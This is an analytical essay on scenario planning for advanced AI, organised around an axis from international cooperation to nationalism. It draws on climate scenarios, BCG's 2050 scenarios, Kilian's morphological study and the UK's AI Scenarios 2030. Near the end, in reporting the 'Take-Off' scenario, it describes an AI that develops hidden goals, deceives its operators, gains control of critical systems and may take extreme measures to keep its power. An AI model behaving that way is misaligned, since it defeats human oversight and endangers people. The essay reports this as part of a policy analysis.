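# International cooperation or nationalism as an axis in scenarios for advanced AI

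## What a critical uncertainty is, and why cooperation between states counts as one for AI

People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often describe several contrasting futures instead of making one prediction. Many of these futures differ in how states deal with each other. In some, governments agree on common rules for the most capable AI systems, while in others each government treats AI as a national asset and tries to get ahead of the rest. Planners draw this difference as an axis, a line with international cooperation at one end and nationalism at the other.

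The practice comes from scenario planning, a group of methods for making decisions when nobody can predict the conditions ahead. A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, which planners use to test their plans rather than as a prediction. A scenario set is a small group of contrasting scenarios that planners use together. Analysts at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell developed the best-known version of the method in the 1970s. Johansen recounts one of their results in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (2018), a paper on Norwegian defence planning. By 1972 the analysts had worked out that demand for oil was outrunning supply so badly that only ten years of low economic growth would close the gap. They took rising prices as settled and dropped every future with cheap, stable oil, so they could focus their scenarios on what was still uncertain.

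### How scenarios differ from forecasts

A forecast is a best estimate of what will happen. According to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the UK Government Office for Science's manual for policy teams, most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume that the whole system will keep working the same way. They become less reliable over longer periods because the system changes. AI is even harder to forecast. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that applies scenario planning to AI, points out that good forecasters start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. Transformative AI, whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, has no obvious group of similar events to count. In a tournament whose results the Forecasting Research Institute released in 2023, subject experts and practised forecasters debated the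 risk of human extinction from AI for months, and their estimates still did not converge.

Scenarios don't make forecasts unnecessary, though. Suppose a ministry in a middle power (a state with influence and resources but no leading AI developer) has to decide whether to test imported AI systems itself or rely on test results that other countries share. Relying on others is cheap and works well as long as states cooperate. If they stop sharing, the ministry knows almost nothing about the systems its citizens use. Checking a policy against each scenario in a set like this is called a stress test. GO-Science advises taking forward the options that work in every scenario, revising those that work in none, and adapting the rest or holding them as contingency plans. The ministry will then want forecasters to estimate how likely the unfavourable scenarios are.

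### Choosing what the scenarios differ on

The future could vary in endless ways, so planners have to choose which forces to build scenarios around. GO-Science has a group list the forces that could shape its policy area and map each one by how important it is and how certain its outcome is. Important forces with a fairly certain outcome call for action now. The group can set aside unimportant forces, or monitor them if their direction is unclear. Forces that are both important and uncertain are called critical uncertainties, and the group builds its scenarios from these. The map depends on what the group knows, so GO-Science suggests bringing in outside experts in case the group has missed something.

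The simplest way to turn critical uncertainties into a set is the two-by-two matrix. Planners pick two of them, stretch each between two plausible extremes, and cross the lines. Here is a small example, with cooperation as one axis and the speed of technical progress as the other:

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| **States cooperate** | Governments have years to agree on safety tests, and may lose interest | Common rules exist, but new systems keep outgrowing them |
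| **States compete** | Rival chips, models and standards slowly harden into blocs | Each government fears that a short delay will cost it the lead |

GO-Science says the two axes of a 2x2 scenario matrix should be independent of each other. If the speed of AI progress largely decided whether states cooperate, two of the four boxes would describe worlds that are very unlikely to occur. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, a paper on how practitioners use the matrix, finds that their interpretations of the method vary a good deal even within one school of planning.

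Scenarios built on two axes leave out many factors. Morphological analysis, whose general form goes back to the astronomer Fritz Zwicky, includes more of them. Planners list the possible values of each factor, form every combination, and then remove the inconsistent ones. Suppose that states either share rules or compete, that foreign inspectors either can or cannot enter AI data centres, and that progress is either fast or slow. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If the planners judge that states competing for the lead would never admit a rival's inspectors, they remove the two combinations that pair competition with inspection, and six remain.

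The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added, and six factors with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, too many to read one by one. Planners can instead judge pairs of values, as Johansen explains. There are 15 ways to pick two factors out of six, and each pick has 16 pairs of values, so the planners have 240 pairs to judge. They reject a pair if its two values contradict each other or if the pair is impossible or highly improbable in the real world. Each rejection eliminates all 256 combinations that contain the pair. According to Johansen, it is not unusual for this check to remove more than 90% of the combinations.

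Convergence Analysis describes an AI study of this kind by Kilian and colleagues, with 14 factors and just over 15 million combinations. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each factor and used a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters of answers. Convergence Analysis cautions that, as predictions, the scenarios can be no better than the experts' forecasts. The study treats race dynamics, the competitive pressure that pushes rivals to build AI faster and with less care, as a separate factor from the international bodies that exist when advanced AI arrives, whereas a single cooperation axis combines them.

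### What the two poles mean

At the cooperation pole, states agree on common rules, share safety information and accept checks on what they do. At the nationalism pole, they treat AI as a national asset, restrict access to it and compete for the lead. In practice, people use both words for several different things.

"Nationalism" often means rivalry for the lead, as in President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). It can also mean self-reliance, where a state wants its own chips and models so that no foreign supplier can cut it off. Such a state need not be trying to beat anyone, and it could sign every safety agreement on offer. The word can also mean state control of the developers. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like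 the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. That proposal combined state control with rivalry, but a state can have one without the other. A government that controls its laboratories might find a treaty easier to keep, since it could order them to comply.

The meaning of "cooperation" depends on who takes part. The participants may be a few allies, such as the United States and the United Kingdom; the United States and China, the two countries at the forefront of AI; or the whole world, which is the goal of *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It proposes an international scale of AI risks, modeled on the one for nuclear accidents, and notes that joint assessments of the most serious risks still involve only a few countries.

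Cooperation among allies can work against cooperation with China. Allies may pool their research to stay ahead of China, and one planner could classify that scenario as cooperation while another classifies it as nationalism. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) offers the more hopeful view that lasting arrangements often start among a few partners and widen as trust builds. That seems right for a group that is open to new members, but doubtful for one formed to keep another country out.

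Cooperation also has drawbacks, so that pole is not good by definition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is backed by 29 governments, coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves countries less room to experiment with different rules, and can involve very long negotiations.

### The case for the axis

Cooperation is important enough to qualify because the harms of AI cross borders. A company can train a system in one country and sell it in another, and the system may do damage in a third. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, countries without strong coordination find it harder to deal with harm from abroad, with firms that relocate to escape strict rules, and with national standards that don't fit together. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how even well-governed states remain exposed through shared infrastructure, data flows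 and supply chains. A lack of cooperation could also do damage directly. Rendall and colleagues argue that in a US-China race a country might lose to its rival, stumble into war, or help to create an uncontrolled superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

A serious opposing view holds that a large enough national lead makes a country safe without anyone's cooperation. US Vice President JD Vance took this view in Paris when he argued that only American leadership could protect American AI. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski similarly held that a great imbalance of power prevents war, because the stronger side has no need to fight and the weaker would be foolish to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sets out the case for relying on a national lead and rejects it, arguing that unrestrained development will soon bring new cyberattacks and misinformation, and later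 perhaps systems that no one can control. This reply is most convincing on loss of control, since a lead over China doesn't protect a country from its own AI system. It does less to answer Organski, whose argument is about deterring other states. But even if Organski was right, his argument reassures only the leading country, and how the leaders behave still matters a great deal to every other government.

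The direction is uncertain because states have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several regions, notes that no country gains from AI accidents or malicious users, so even competitors have an interest in sharing some safety research. But *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* observes that competition also gives states and firms a motive to hide what their systems can do. This makes their promises hard to believe.

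Both tendencies were visible in the autumn of 2026. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and set up a regular dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said that in November they also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Trump has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The November meeting took place amid fresh friction over American restrictions on AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

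Some researchers think the direction is less open than this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the incentives favour cooperation overall, provided that the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. Their argument depends largely on that condition, and nobody knows whether it will hold. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) raises a more difficult objection. It predicts "fragmented coexistence", with lasting cooperation where the stakes look low, such as on transparency standards, and unmanaged competition where governments think their survival is at risk. If so, the mixture of late 2026 may be lasting rather than transitional, and a single axis from cooperation to nationalism would not represent it well.

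The axis also has to be able to vary at any given level of technical progress, or it would add nothing to a scenario that already specifies the technology. In principle, the same system could appear in a world with inspectors or one without them. Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* supports treating the two separately. It distinguishes technical questions, such as what future systems can do and when they arrive, from questions about who builds them and about when and how governance can work.

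The biggest doubt about the axis is that faster progress may itself cause rivalry. Rendall and colleagues explain that AI that helps to build better AI could set off an "intelligence explosion", a very quick run of improvements ending in superintelligence. The country that got there first might gain a decisive advantage, so each government would fear being overtaken. Whatever one did to protect itself would then alarm the others, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side has to guess at the other's strength. Katzke and Futerman add in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence could undermine the stability that nuclear deterrence now provides. On this reasoning, few plausible scenarios would fall in the box of the matrix that combines fast progress with cooperation.

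It probably isn't empty. Rendall and colleagues also list ways in which advanced AI could help states cooperate, such as monitoring arms control agreements or making commitments binding, and they concede that the overall effect is very hard to predict. Governments' expectations matter as much as the technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that tension may rise even if superintelligence is a long way off, because some governments will treat AI as a winner-take-all contest anyway. If rivalry depends on what governments believe, two worlds with identical technology can differ in how much their states cooperate. Governments can also try to change those beliefs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive lead against its rivals, and finds this difficult if they are already convinced of the worst,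 but more promising if they are still unsure.

So the two axes are not fully independent. Fast progress seems likely to favour rivalry without ruling out cooperation. A two-by-two matrix doesn't show this, because its four boxes are the same size. A morphological grid can show it if planners score how strongly two outcomes support or oppose each other, from −2 to +2, as GO-Science allows, instead of only keeping or deleting the pair.

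### An outside condition, an outcome or a choice

Convergence Analysis also observes that a condition one actor has to accept may be something another can change. For the ministry in the middle power, cooperation between Washington and Beijing is an outside condition. The ministry can prepare for cooperation or its absence but has little influence over which it gets. An analyst who wants to know how a race begins treats cooperation as the result of things like mistrust, accidents and the speed of progress. For the American and Chinese governments, cooperation is partly a choice, though neither can make it alone, because an offer to cooperate achieves little if the other side turns it down. The stress test suits the ministry well but the White House less so, because a scenario in which the United States refuses to cooperate is partly a test of the White House's own decisions.

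## World scenarios for 2040 to 2100 that turn on cooperation

Climate researchers contrasted a connected world with a divided one well before AI planners did. Estimating the temperature in 2100 requires assumptions about how people will live and how governments will deal with each other for the rest of the century. Nobody can forecast these things, so the researchers wrote scenarios. Several later sets of AI scenarios follow the same pattern.

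### Connected and divided worlds in climate research

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published emissions scenarios based on four storylines. The storylines differ in whether the world develops globally or region by region, and in whether people care more about economic growth or the environment. In A2, which combines regional development with a focus on growth, countries rely on themselves, new technology spreads slowly, and the world's population reaches about 15 billion by 2100. In A1, which combines global development with a focus on growth, the population peaks around 2050 and then falls to about 7 billion.

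"Global", though, referred mostly to trade, the exchange of ideas, and converging incomes, more than to cooperation between governments. The IPCC deliberately left new climate treaties out of all the scenarios. A connected world was also not necessarily a clean one, since the version of A1 that relies on fossil fuels produces more carbon dioxide over the century than A2 does.

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a UN-backed study from 2005, also separated connected worlds from regional ones. Its other axis was whether societies deal with environmental problems early or wait until they have to. *Projected Impacts of Climate and Land-Use Change*, a paper that uses these scenarios to study threats to birds, describes the two regional worlds. In "Order from Strength", countries care most about security, neglect public goods, and have the slowest economic growth of the four scenarios. In "Adapting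 Mosaic", people also focus on their own region, but they strengthen local institutions and look after local ecosystems, and growth starts low and then rises.

Researchers later replaced the IPCC's storylines with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five accounts of how societies could develop this century. The third, "regional rivalry", is the closest to the nationalist end of the axis. In it, nationalism revives, and worries about security and competitiveness lead countries to focus on their own affairs. *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* summarises it as fragmentation, divergence and weakened global institutions.

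The pathways no longer use cooperation as an axis. Their two axes are how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a warmer climate, and a world of regional rivalry would find both hard. The researchers began with the outcomes they cared about and then asked what kinds of society would produce them. AI planners could do the same. For instance, they could start from how hard it would be to stop a dangerous system and treat rivalry as one of several causes of that difficulty.

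The pathways contain little about AI, which has begun to worry climate researchers. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) expects AI to affect all the pathways' key elements soon and warns that it could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete. *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* describes how, if global oversight is weak, misinformation and powerful technology companies could erode the institutions that climate agreements depend on. The regional rivalry pathway already covers some of this implicitly. But a breakthrough to AGI might disrupt the social and economic relationships underlying all five pathways, and researchers would then need a new framework.

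*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* proposes a more modest change to existing scenarios than a new framework. It builds scenarios from the growth of AI, climate policy and AI policy, and finds that total carbon dioxide emissions by 2040 could range from 11% above to 1.4% below a baseline without AI's effects. This small range doesn't rule out the need for a new framework, because the model assumes a working world economy and adds AI to it, whereas the worry about AGI is that it would change the economy itself.

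### Crises that push states together or apart

The US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the American government, published *Global Trends 2040* in 2021. According to its chapter *Scenarios for 2040*, on the website of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, three questions shaped the report's five scenarios: how severe the coming global challenges will be, how states and other actors will engage with the world, and what states will prioritise. Cooperation falls mainly under the question about engagement, but the severity of the challenges matters just as much.

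The placings in the right-hand column below are a judgement, since the Council did not arrange its scenarios along a single axis.

| Scenario | The world in 2040 | Place between cooperation and rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Renaissance of Democracies** | The United States leads a resurgence of democracies | Cooperation among allies, rivalry with China |
| **A World Adrift** | China is the leading state but does not dominate | Closer to rivalry, with weak common rules |
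| **Competitive Coexistence** | The United States and China both prosper and compete for leadership of a divided world | In the middle |
| **Separate Silos** | Globalisation has broken down, and blocs protect their members | Nationalism pole, mostly in the form of self-reliance |
| **Tragedy and Mobilization** | Popular movements force radical change after environmental disasters | Cooperation pole |

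Rivalry between the United States and China largely defines the first three worlds, where global problems worsen gradually. The other two follow severe shocks. In Separate Silos, governments respond to mounting threats by retreating into economic and security blocs. In Tragedy and Mobilization, the European Union and China lead a global coalition after a food crisis. The Council evidently thought that a disaster could push states toward cooperation or away from it.

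People often assume that governments will cooperate on AI once something goes badly wrong. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, built "AI Abundance", one of its scenarios for 2050, on that idea. *Beyond Tomorrow* (Lang, Iny and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario year by year. Until 2031 governments avoid regulating AI because each hopes to benefit from its own national champions. From 2032, AI-assisted cyberattacks disable hospitals, energy grids and transport, and affect more than a billion people. Nobody identifies the attackers, but most people assume they are states trying to slow their rivals. In 2035 governments sign a treaty that opens every AI model with more than 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to auditing, and they set up an international agency to enforce it.

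The treaty is the least convincing step. Attacks that everyone blames on rival states seem at least as likely to lead to retaliation, or to something like Separate Silos, as to a treaty. An accident with no foreign culprit would be a better reason for common rules, since each government could see that it might be next. Planners who rely on a disaster to bring states together should also plan for one that divides them.

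In BCG's AI Abundance scenario, labour productivity in high-income countries grows by 5.7% a year, compared with 2% today, and average working time falls from about 2,100 hours a year to 1,600. In "Battling Blocs", where mutually distrustful groups of countries have cut their economic ties, governments' average defence spending rises from 2.4% of GDP to 7%, slightly above the Cold War peak of 6.2%. The world economy grows by 5% a year in AI Abundance and 1.8% in Battling Blocs. At those rates, after 25 years it would be about 3.4 times as large in AI Abundance and 1.6 times as large in Battling Blocs.

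That gap can't be attributed to nationalism alone, because AI Abundance has an industrial revolution in robotics, cheap clean energy and far better batteries as well as a treaty. Some of those advances might have arrived without the treaty. To isolate the effect of cooperation, BCG would have needed a third scenario with the same technology and no treaty.

### When companies hold the power

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), later published in the journal *Futures*, is an early attempt to map scenarios for advanced AI as climate researchers had done for emissions. It divides rivalry into finer categories than most later sets of scenarios do.

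This is the morphological analysis that Convergence Analysis describes. In *AI Alternative Futures*, the worksheet Kilian sent to respondents, four of the 14 factors (Kilian calls them dimensions) have four possible conditions each, and the other ten have three. This gives the study's 15 million combinations (4⁴ × 3¹⁰).

One of the dimensions is "race dynamics". *Definitions for Conditions*, a guide for people taking the survey, describes its four conditions:

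- **Cooperation:** governments and companies treat AI as a global public good and work together more.
- **Isolation:** governments turn protectionist, and companies compete within regions or national borders, with different technical standards in each.
- **Monopolization:** technology companies buy up smaller firms and talent until they control the direction of research and, at the extreme, escape the reach of governments.
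- **AI arms race:** governments declare AI a strategic national asset, take control of research and use leading companies as an arm of military power.

Isolation and the arms race both belong near the nationalism pole, though governments try to dominate each other only in the arms race. Monopolization doesn't fit on the axis, because the axis describes how states behave and in that world states have lost much of their power. BCG's set includes a similar world, "Digital Darwinism", in which governments retreat, corporations dominate, and the richest 1% hold nearly half of the world's wealth. Testing a policy only against cooperating and competing states would leave out such a world.

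Kilian's grid has a separate dimension for international governance, which ranges from weak institutions to a safety regime with inspections like those for nuclear material. A scenario can therefore combine a race with strong rules, much as the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on missiles during their arms race. An axis that runs from cooperation to nationalism has no obvious place for this combination.

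Respondents rated every condition for likelihood and impact. They rated likelihood on a five-step scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", with probability bands from 0–10% to 91–100% as a guide. They rated impact, also in five steps, by how much the condition would increase or decrease security if it came about. They also reported how familiar they were with AI safety, AI governance and long-term risk. Kilian wanted to sort the conditions as in a risk matrix, to separate likely and dangerous conditions from unlikely and harmless ones.

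The survey's design has weaknesses. Kilian told respondents in *Rank the Plausibility of Each Scenario Parameter*, the online form of the survey, that the project was "not about prediction or forecast", yet a percentage scale encourages people to forecast. The impact rating also combined society, technical safety and international security in one answer, so someone who thought an arms race would both speed up safety research and make war more likely could not record both effects. The respondents were not a representative sample of experts. Kilian and colleagues describe them as domain experts from the public and private sectors, but Kilian also recruited through an open call on an internet forum.

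Respondents were increasingly uncertain about the scenario of a single powerful AI agent and more confident in one where many AI systems interact. They were also more concerned about alignment failures, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and about systems that seek influence. The survey predates ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, so its ratings are a poor guide to what experts think now. Newer surveys can draw on larger panels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, surveyed 272 international experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing others' responses.

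### Agreements that restrain AI and agreements that speed it up

*Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change*, an article in the journal *AI & Society*, divides the other end of the axis into separate scenarios for 2045. Each scenario combines one form of world order, one climate path and one AI path, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the article by the consulting firm OwnYourAI.

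| World order | Emissions | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Anarchy**, in which markets and powerful companies dominate | High | Unrestricted acceleration |
| **Cooperation through shared norms** | Medium | Restraint |
| **Cooperation through formal regimes** | Medium | Rapid acceleration |
| **A world state** | Low | Controlled, intensive use |

States cooperate in both of the middle worlds, but AI progress slows down in one and speeds up in the other. The theories behind these worlds may explain the difference. The norms-based world comes from the English School, a tradition in international relations which holds that states can form a society with shared expectations without a government above them. Norms work mainly through disapproval and are easiest to keep when they forbid something, as the norm against chemical weapons does. They provide no budget or staff for joint projects, so this world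 is better suited to restraint than to building AI together.

The regime-based world comes from neoliberal institutionalism, whose supporters argue that states set up formal institutions because each expects to gain from them. Written rules make partners more predictable and free-riding harder. Common rules for AI could open foreign markets and reassure investors, so companies would develop AI faster. States that joined to grow richer would also resist any rule that greatly slowed their growth.

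These pairings are plausible but not inevitable. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a formal regime, phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A norm of restraint on AI could also prove fragile, because a government can train a powerful system in secret and other governments can't disapprove of something they haven't seen. Of the four worlds, the norms-based one seems the hardest to sustain until 2045 unless states add some form of verification, which would put them well on the way to a formal regime.

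Still, the contrast shows that the axis doesn't distinguish between cooperation to slow AI down and cooperation to help it spread. A company that sells AI systems would prosper in the regime-based world and struggle in the norms-based one, though both are near the cooperation end of the axis.

In the anarchic world, states have dwindled, and a company called Neos has taken over parts of the American armed forces and sells places in enclosed biospheres to people who can pay. This world isn't nationalist either, and no scenario in the set has strong states competing for the lead. The world state emerges after AI crises and a 2035 UN treaty that bans autonomous weapons. BCG's scenario also has a treaty in 2035, and in both cases disaster comes before cooperation.

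Four world orders, four AI paths and three levels of emissions allow 48 combinations, and the set presents four of them. Each world order appears only once, so the set describes one way a world state might use AI, but readers can't tell whether a world state with unrestricted AI would also be possible.

### What a horizon of decades adds, and what nobody can test

Over a long horizon, a scenario's world can move along the axis. AI Abundance begins with governments protecting their national champions, followed by three years of cyberattacks and then fifteen years under a treaty. A planner would place it at the nationalism pole in 2033 but at the cooperation pole in 2040. Scenarios that stop after five years can't show that reversal. They also leave out slow changes that affect what states can afford to do. BCG points out that some of these, such as the ageing of China and many rich countries,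 are fairly easy to forecast even over 25 years.

Long-range planners tend to imagine futures much like the present, which *Excluded futures* calls a continuity bias in scenario assessments. The paper contrasts these futures with the broader range considered by the Global Scenario Group, an international team formed in 1995. The Group divided possible futures into worlds that continue current patterns, worlds that break down into disorder or authoritarian rule, and worlds that transform themselves for the better.

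BCG's scenarios show how the bias can enter. In the fastest one, the world economy grows by 5% a year over 25 years, compared with a record high of 4.8%. Lang and colleagues exclude the "Singularity", a runaway advance in AI, from all four scenarios because they consider it unlikely, and discuss it separately as a shock. That might be acceptable to a company deciding where to build a factory, but it leaves out the case that planners for transformative AI most need to consider. The cooperation axis may not apply to that case, since governments may no longer be making the decisions.

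Nobody can test these scenarios before their end dates, and partial checks are harder than they were for climate scenarios. Researchers measure emissions every year and can compare them with the paths the IPCC published in 2000, but cooperation has no standard unit. Some of the 20 indicators for which BCG gives figures could serve as substitutes, though they are better at detecting conflict than cooperation. A rise in defence spending towards 7% of GDP would clearly indicate Battling Blocs. In AI Abundance, BCG's most cooperative AI scenario, defence spending is 2.5% of GDP, compared with 2.4% now, and trade falls from 57% of GDP to 55%, so by those two measures the scenario looks almost the same as the present. An index of restrictions on digital trade, which drops from 0.13 to 0.02, would be more useful, but in BCG's scenario cooperation doesn't start until 2035.

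Experts disagree about how widely advanced AI will spread even by 2035. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed them for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, and 54% expected the most advanced capabilities to spread to dozens of states and other groups by then. Answers clustered towards the two ends of a hundred-point scale, with only 10% of respondents choosing a score between 40 and 60. CFR suggests that the experts may disagree about whether larger models will keep improving, or may understand "diffusion" differently. This disagreement matters for long-range scenarios because a treaty among a handful of developers would be very different from one that had to cover dozens of states and private groups.

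## The UK government's AI Scenarios 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios. They stop in 2030, which avoids some of the guesswork of looking decades ahead. *AI Scenarios 2030* scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six critical uncertainties, including "global cooperation". Most scenario sets leave readers to judge for themselves how cooperative each world is. Here readers can compare the cooperation score with the scenario's narrative, and the two don't always match.

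### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science built the first version of the scenarios in a hurry in 2023, for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. It published the results in April 2025. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) sets out the method, which drew on more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government.

The office started from 27 narrow uncertainties, such as whether people can control AI models and whether chip supply chains stay global. It grouped them into five broad ones: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. For each it wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

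Morphological analysis then cut the 32 combinations to 13. The experts voted on these, and the office kept the five that seemed most diverse and interesting. After that, it replaced the extremes with intermediate scores and wrote full stories. The five are therefore neither the most likely of the 13 nor a representative sample of them, and the office gives no probabilities.

The 2023 set hardly used the cooperative half of its geopolitical axis. Its five scenarios scored 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for cooperation. The highest score went to "AI Disappoints", in which the technology stalls and worsening climate change makes governments more willing to work together. The low scores follow partly from the office's decision to write every scenario "policy off", leaving out new UK government action so that a team could add its own policy and see what difference it made. Most of the experts thought a good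 outcome would require government action, so the office also excluded largely favourable futures.

Cooperation between states appears in the office's advice rather than in the scenarios. After each story, the office lists it as a "low regret" action, meaning one worth taking whichever future arrives. The office also tested the scenarios on 32 members of the public. They ranked the importance of safety, capability, use and constraints on AI, but cooperation was not on the list. They liked the AI Disappoints scenario best, mainly because it frightened them least.

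### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science kept the structure for the new edition but rewrote the contents. It separated job losses from the use of AI, which raised the number of uncertainties from five to six. This allowed for a world where most firms use AI but few people lose their jobs. The office also changed "safety" to "security" and called the geopolitical axis "global cooperation" throughout.

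It also merged two of the old scenarios, one about dangerous open-source AI and one about a system so general that nobody could fully test it, into a single scenario called "Take-Off". That made room for "Augmented Growth", a more hopeful scenario that the office added to balance risks with opportunities. Augmented Growth is the only scenario in either edition that scores above 3 for cooperation. Two extremes on each of six axes would allow 64 combinations, but the office describes no new screening or vote.

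The two ends of the axis also changed. At the high end in the 2023 set, international partners share resources and align their regulations, and there is less conflict and less disruption to supply chains. At the low end, they withhold resources, their regulations diverge and there is more conflict. The low end is harsher in the 2026 set, where rivalry over the most powerful and militarised AI "drives international fragmentation and conflict" and AI supply chains break down. At the high end, "nations agree on shared AI governance standards" and supply chains are fairly stable, but strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue.

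Even a 5 therefore describes a world of rivals, well short of the cooperation pole defined earlier, where states also share safety information and accept checks. The office explains that 1 and 5 mark the plausible range for 2030, as seen from 2026, rather than absolute limits. Likewise, a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026, and a 5 for security still leaves some malicious use.

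A relative scale suits a government that has to plan for the next four years, because no scenario would score in the upper half of a scale that ended in a world treaty. But the same score means different things in different editions. In "AI Disappoints", a 3 stands for a growing willingness to cooperate, while in the 2026 scenario "Slow Burn" it stands for rivals who restrict trade and attack each other's computers but stop short of a crisis.

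The office had become more pessimistic about international cooperation by 2026. Its 2023 evidence included the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised the need to manage AI risks together. By 2026 it described global tensions as the highest since the aftermath of the Second World War and noted that the UK had joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement from the 2025 AI summit.

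The table gives the 2026 scores for the three uncertainties that matter most here.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 1 | 1 |

These scores come from the headings in each scenario. The text describing the charts is less precise, and gives about 4 for cooperation in Augmented Growth and about 5 for security in Slow Burn. All the scores are best treated as rough.

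### What cooperation does in each story

In Slow Burn, cooperation means little more than avoiding escalation. AI progress slows after 2028, the United States and China keep competing, and governments restrict trade in what AI developers need. States launch frequent cyberattacks, but AI has strengthened defences enough to limit the damage and the anger. The account of cooperation includes no treaty or common standard, so the middling score depends largely on good cyber defence. Looking ahead to 2040, the office warns that China could overtake the United States and that a sudden breakthrough could catch institutions unprepared, either of which might end the calm of 2030.

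Rivalry is one cause of slow progress in "Open Frontier". Conflict in East Asia and export controls reduce the supply of advanced chips, more than 90% of which come from Taiwan. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and Chinese ones become the default outside the United States and Europe. Western regulations have little influence on the developers of the leading Chinese systems. Rogue AI systems cause outages, and AI-generated content causes several international incidents. By 2040 an adversary of the United States could be in the lead.

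Augmented Growth also has a history of accidents and misuse, but in this scenario the damage leads governments to cooperate. The EU and the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States) agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. Shared red lines keep humans involved in most military uses of AI. Wider international rules also exist, but compliance is partial and hard to verify, and suspicion is growing. In the outlook to 2040, the economy could grow by up to a third over the decade, but dangerous systems could still spread because safety measures remain hard to enforce worldwide.

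The top score seems odd, because standards among allies are a narrow kind of cooperation and it isn't clear how much China has agreed to. The scenario also fits poorly with the policy-off rule. Because the UK belongs to the Five Eyes, the story already assumes that Britain has helped to set the standards, so a UK government team can't use Augmented Growth to find out what would happen if Britain stayed out.

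"Transformation Economy" gets a 1, but it contains no arms race and doesn't resemble the office's description of a 1, which is about militarised rivalry, conflict and broken supply chains. In this scenario, two American companies develop the systems that most people use, and countries such as the UK depend on them for productivity and defence. Continued access depends partly on a country's political alignment, and Britain has little leverage in negotiations. By 2040 the United States could nationalise the companies and restrict access further. "Open Frontier", with its conflict in East Asia and escalating cyberwarfare, fits the description of a 1 better but scores one point higher.

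Transformation Economy mostly describes dependence. The office already uses another axis, distribution and model access, to measure the concentration of AI development, and the scenario also scores 1 there. Counting the same problem on both axes makes the cooperation score hard to interpret.

The Take-Off scenario is consistent with its score. From 2029 the best AI systems outperform human experts at almost every cognitive task, and the rivalry between the United States and China is as tense as the Cold War. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government. The Five Eyes allies get limited access to the partnership's best systems several months late, and the public waits several months more. Even a small lead could leave a rival defenceless against cyberattack, so states take greater risks to avoid falling permanently behind.

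Meanwhile, the leading AI system has developed hidden goals during training. Its operators dismiss the warning signs, partly because they're racing and partly because the system deceives them, and give it control over critical systems. By 2040 the United States could shut out even its allies, and competition over chip supplies could grow into a wider conflict. The AI could take extreme measures to keep its power, which the office says could threaten human existence.

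Alliances also multiply in Take-Off, but there the office treats them as a sign of fragmentation. A single number can't show the difference, which seems to be that allies in Augmented Growth agree on safety rules, while those in Take-Off unite against a rival.

### The causal links

The office explains how it thinks the uncertainties affect each other. The links between cooperation, security and capability are as follows.

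| If this happens | the likely result is | because |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation falls | Security falls | Countries duplicate or oppose each other's safety standards, and racing encourages them to neglect security |
| Cooperation rises | Security rises | Safety standards can only be global if states agree on them |
| Security falls | Cooperation may rise | Serious harm could push states to act together |
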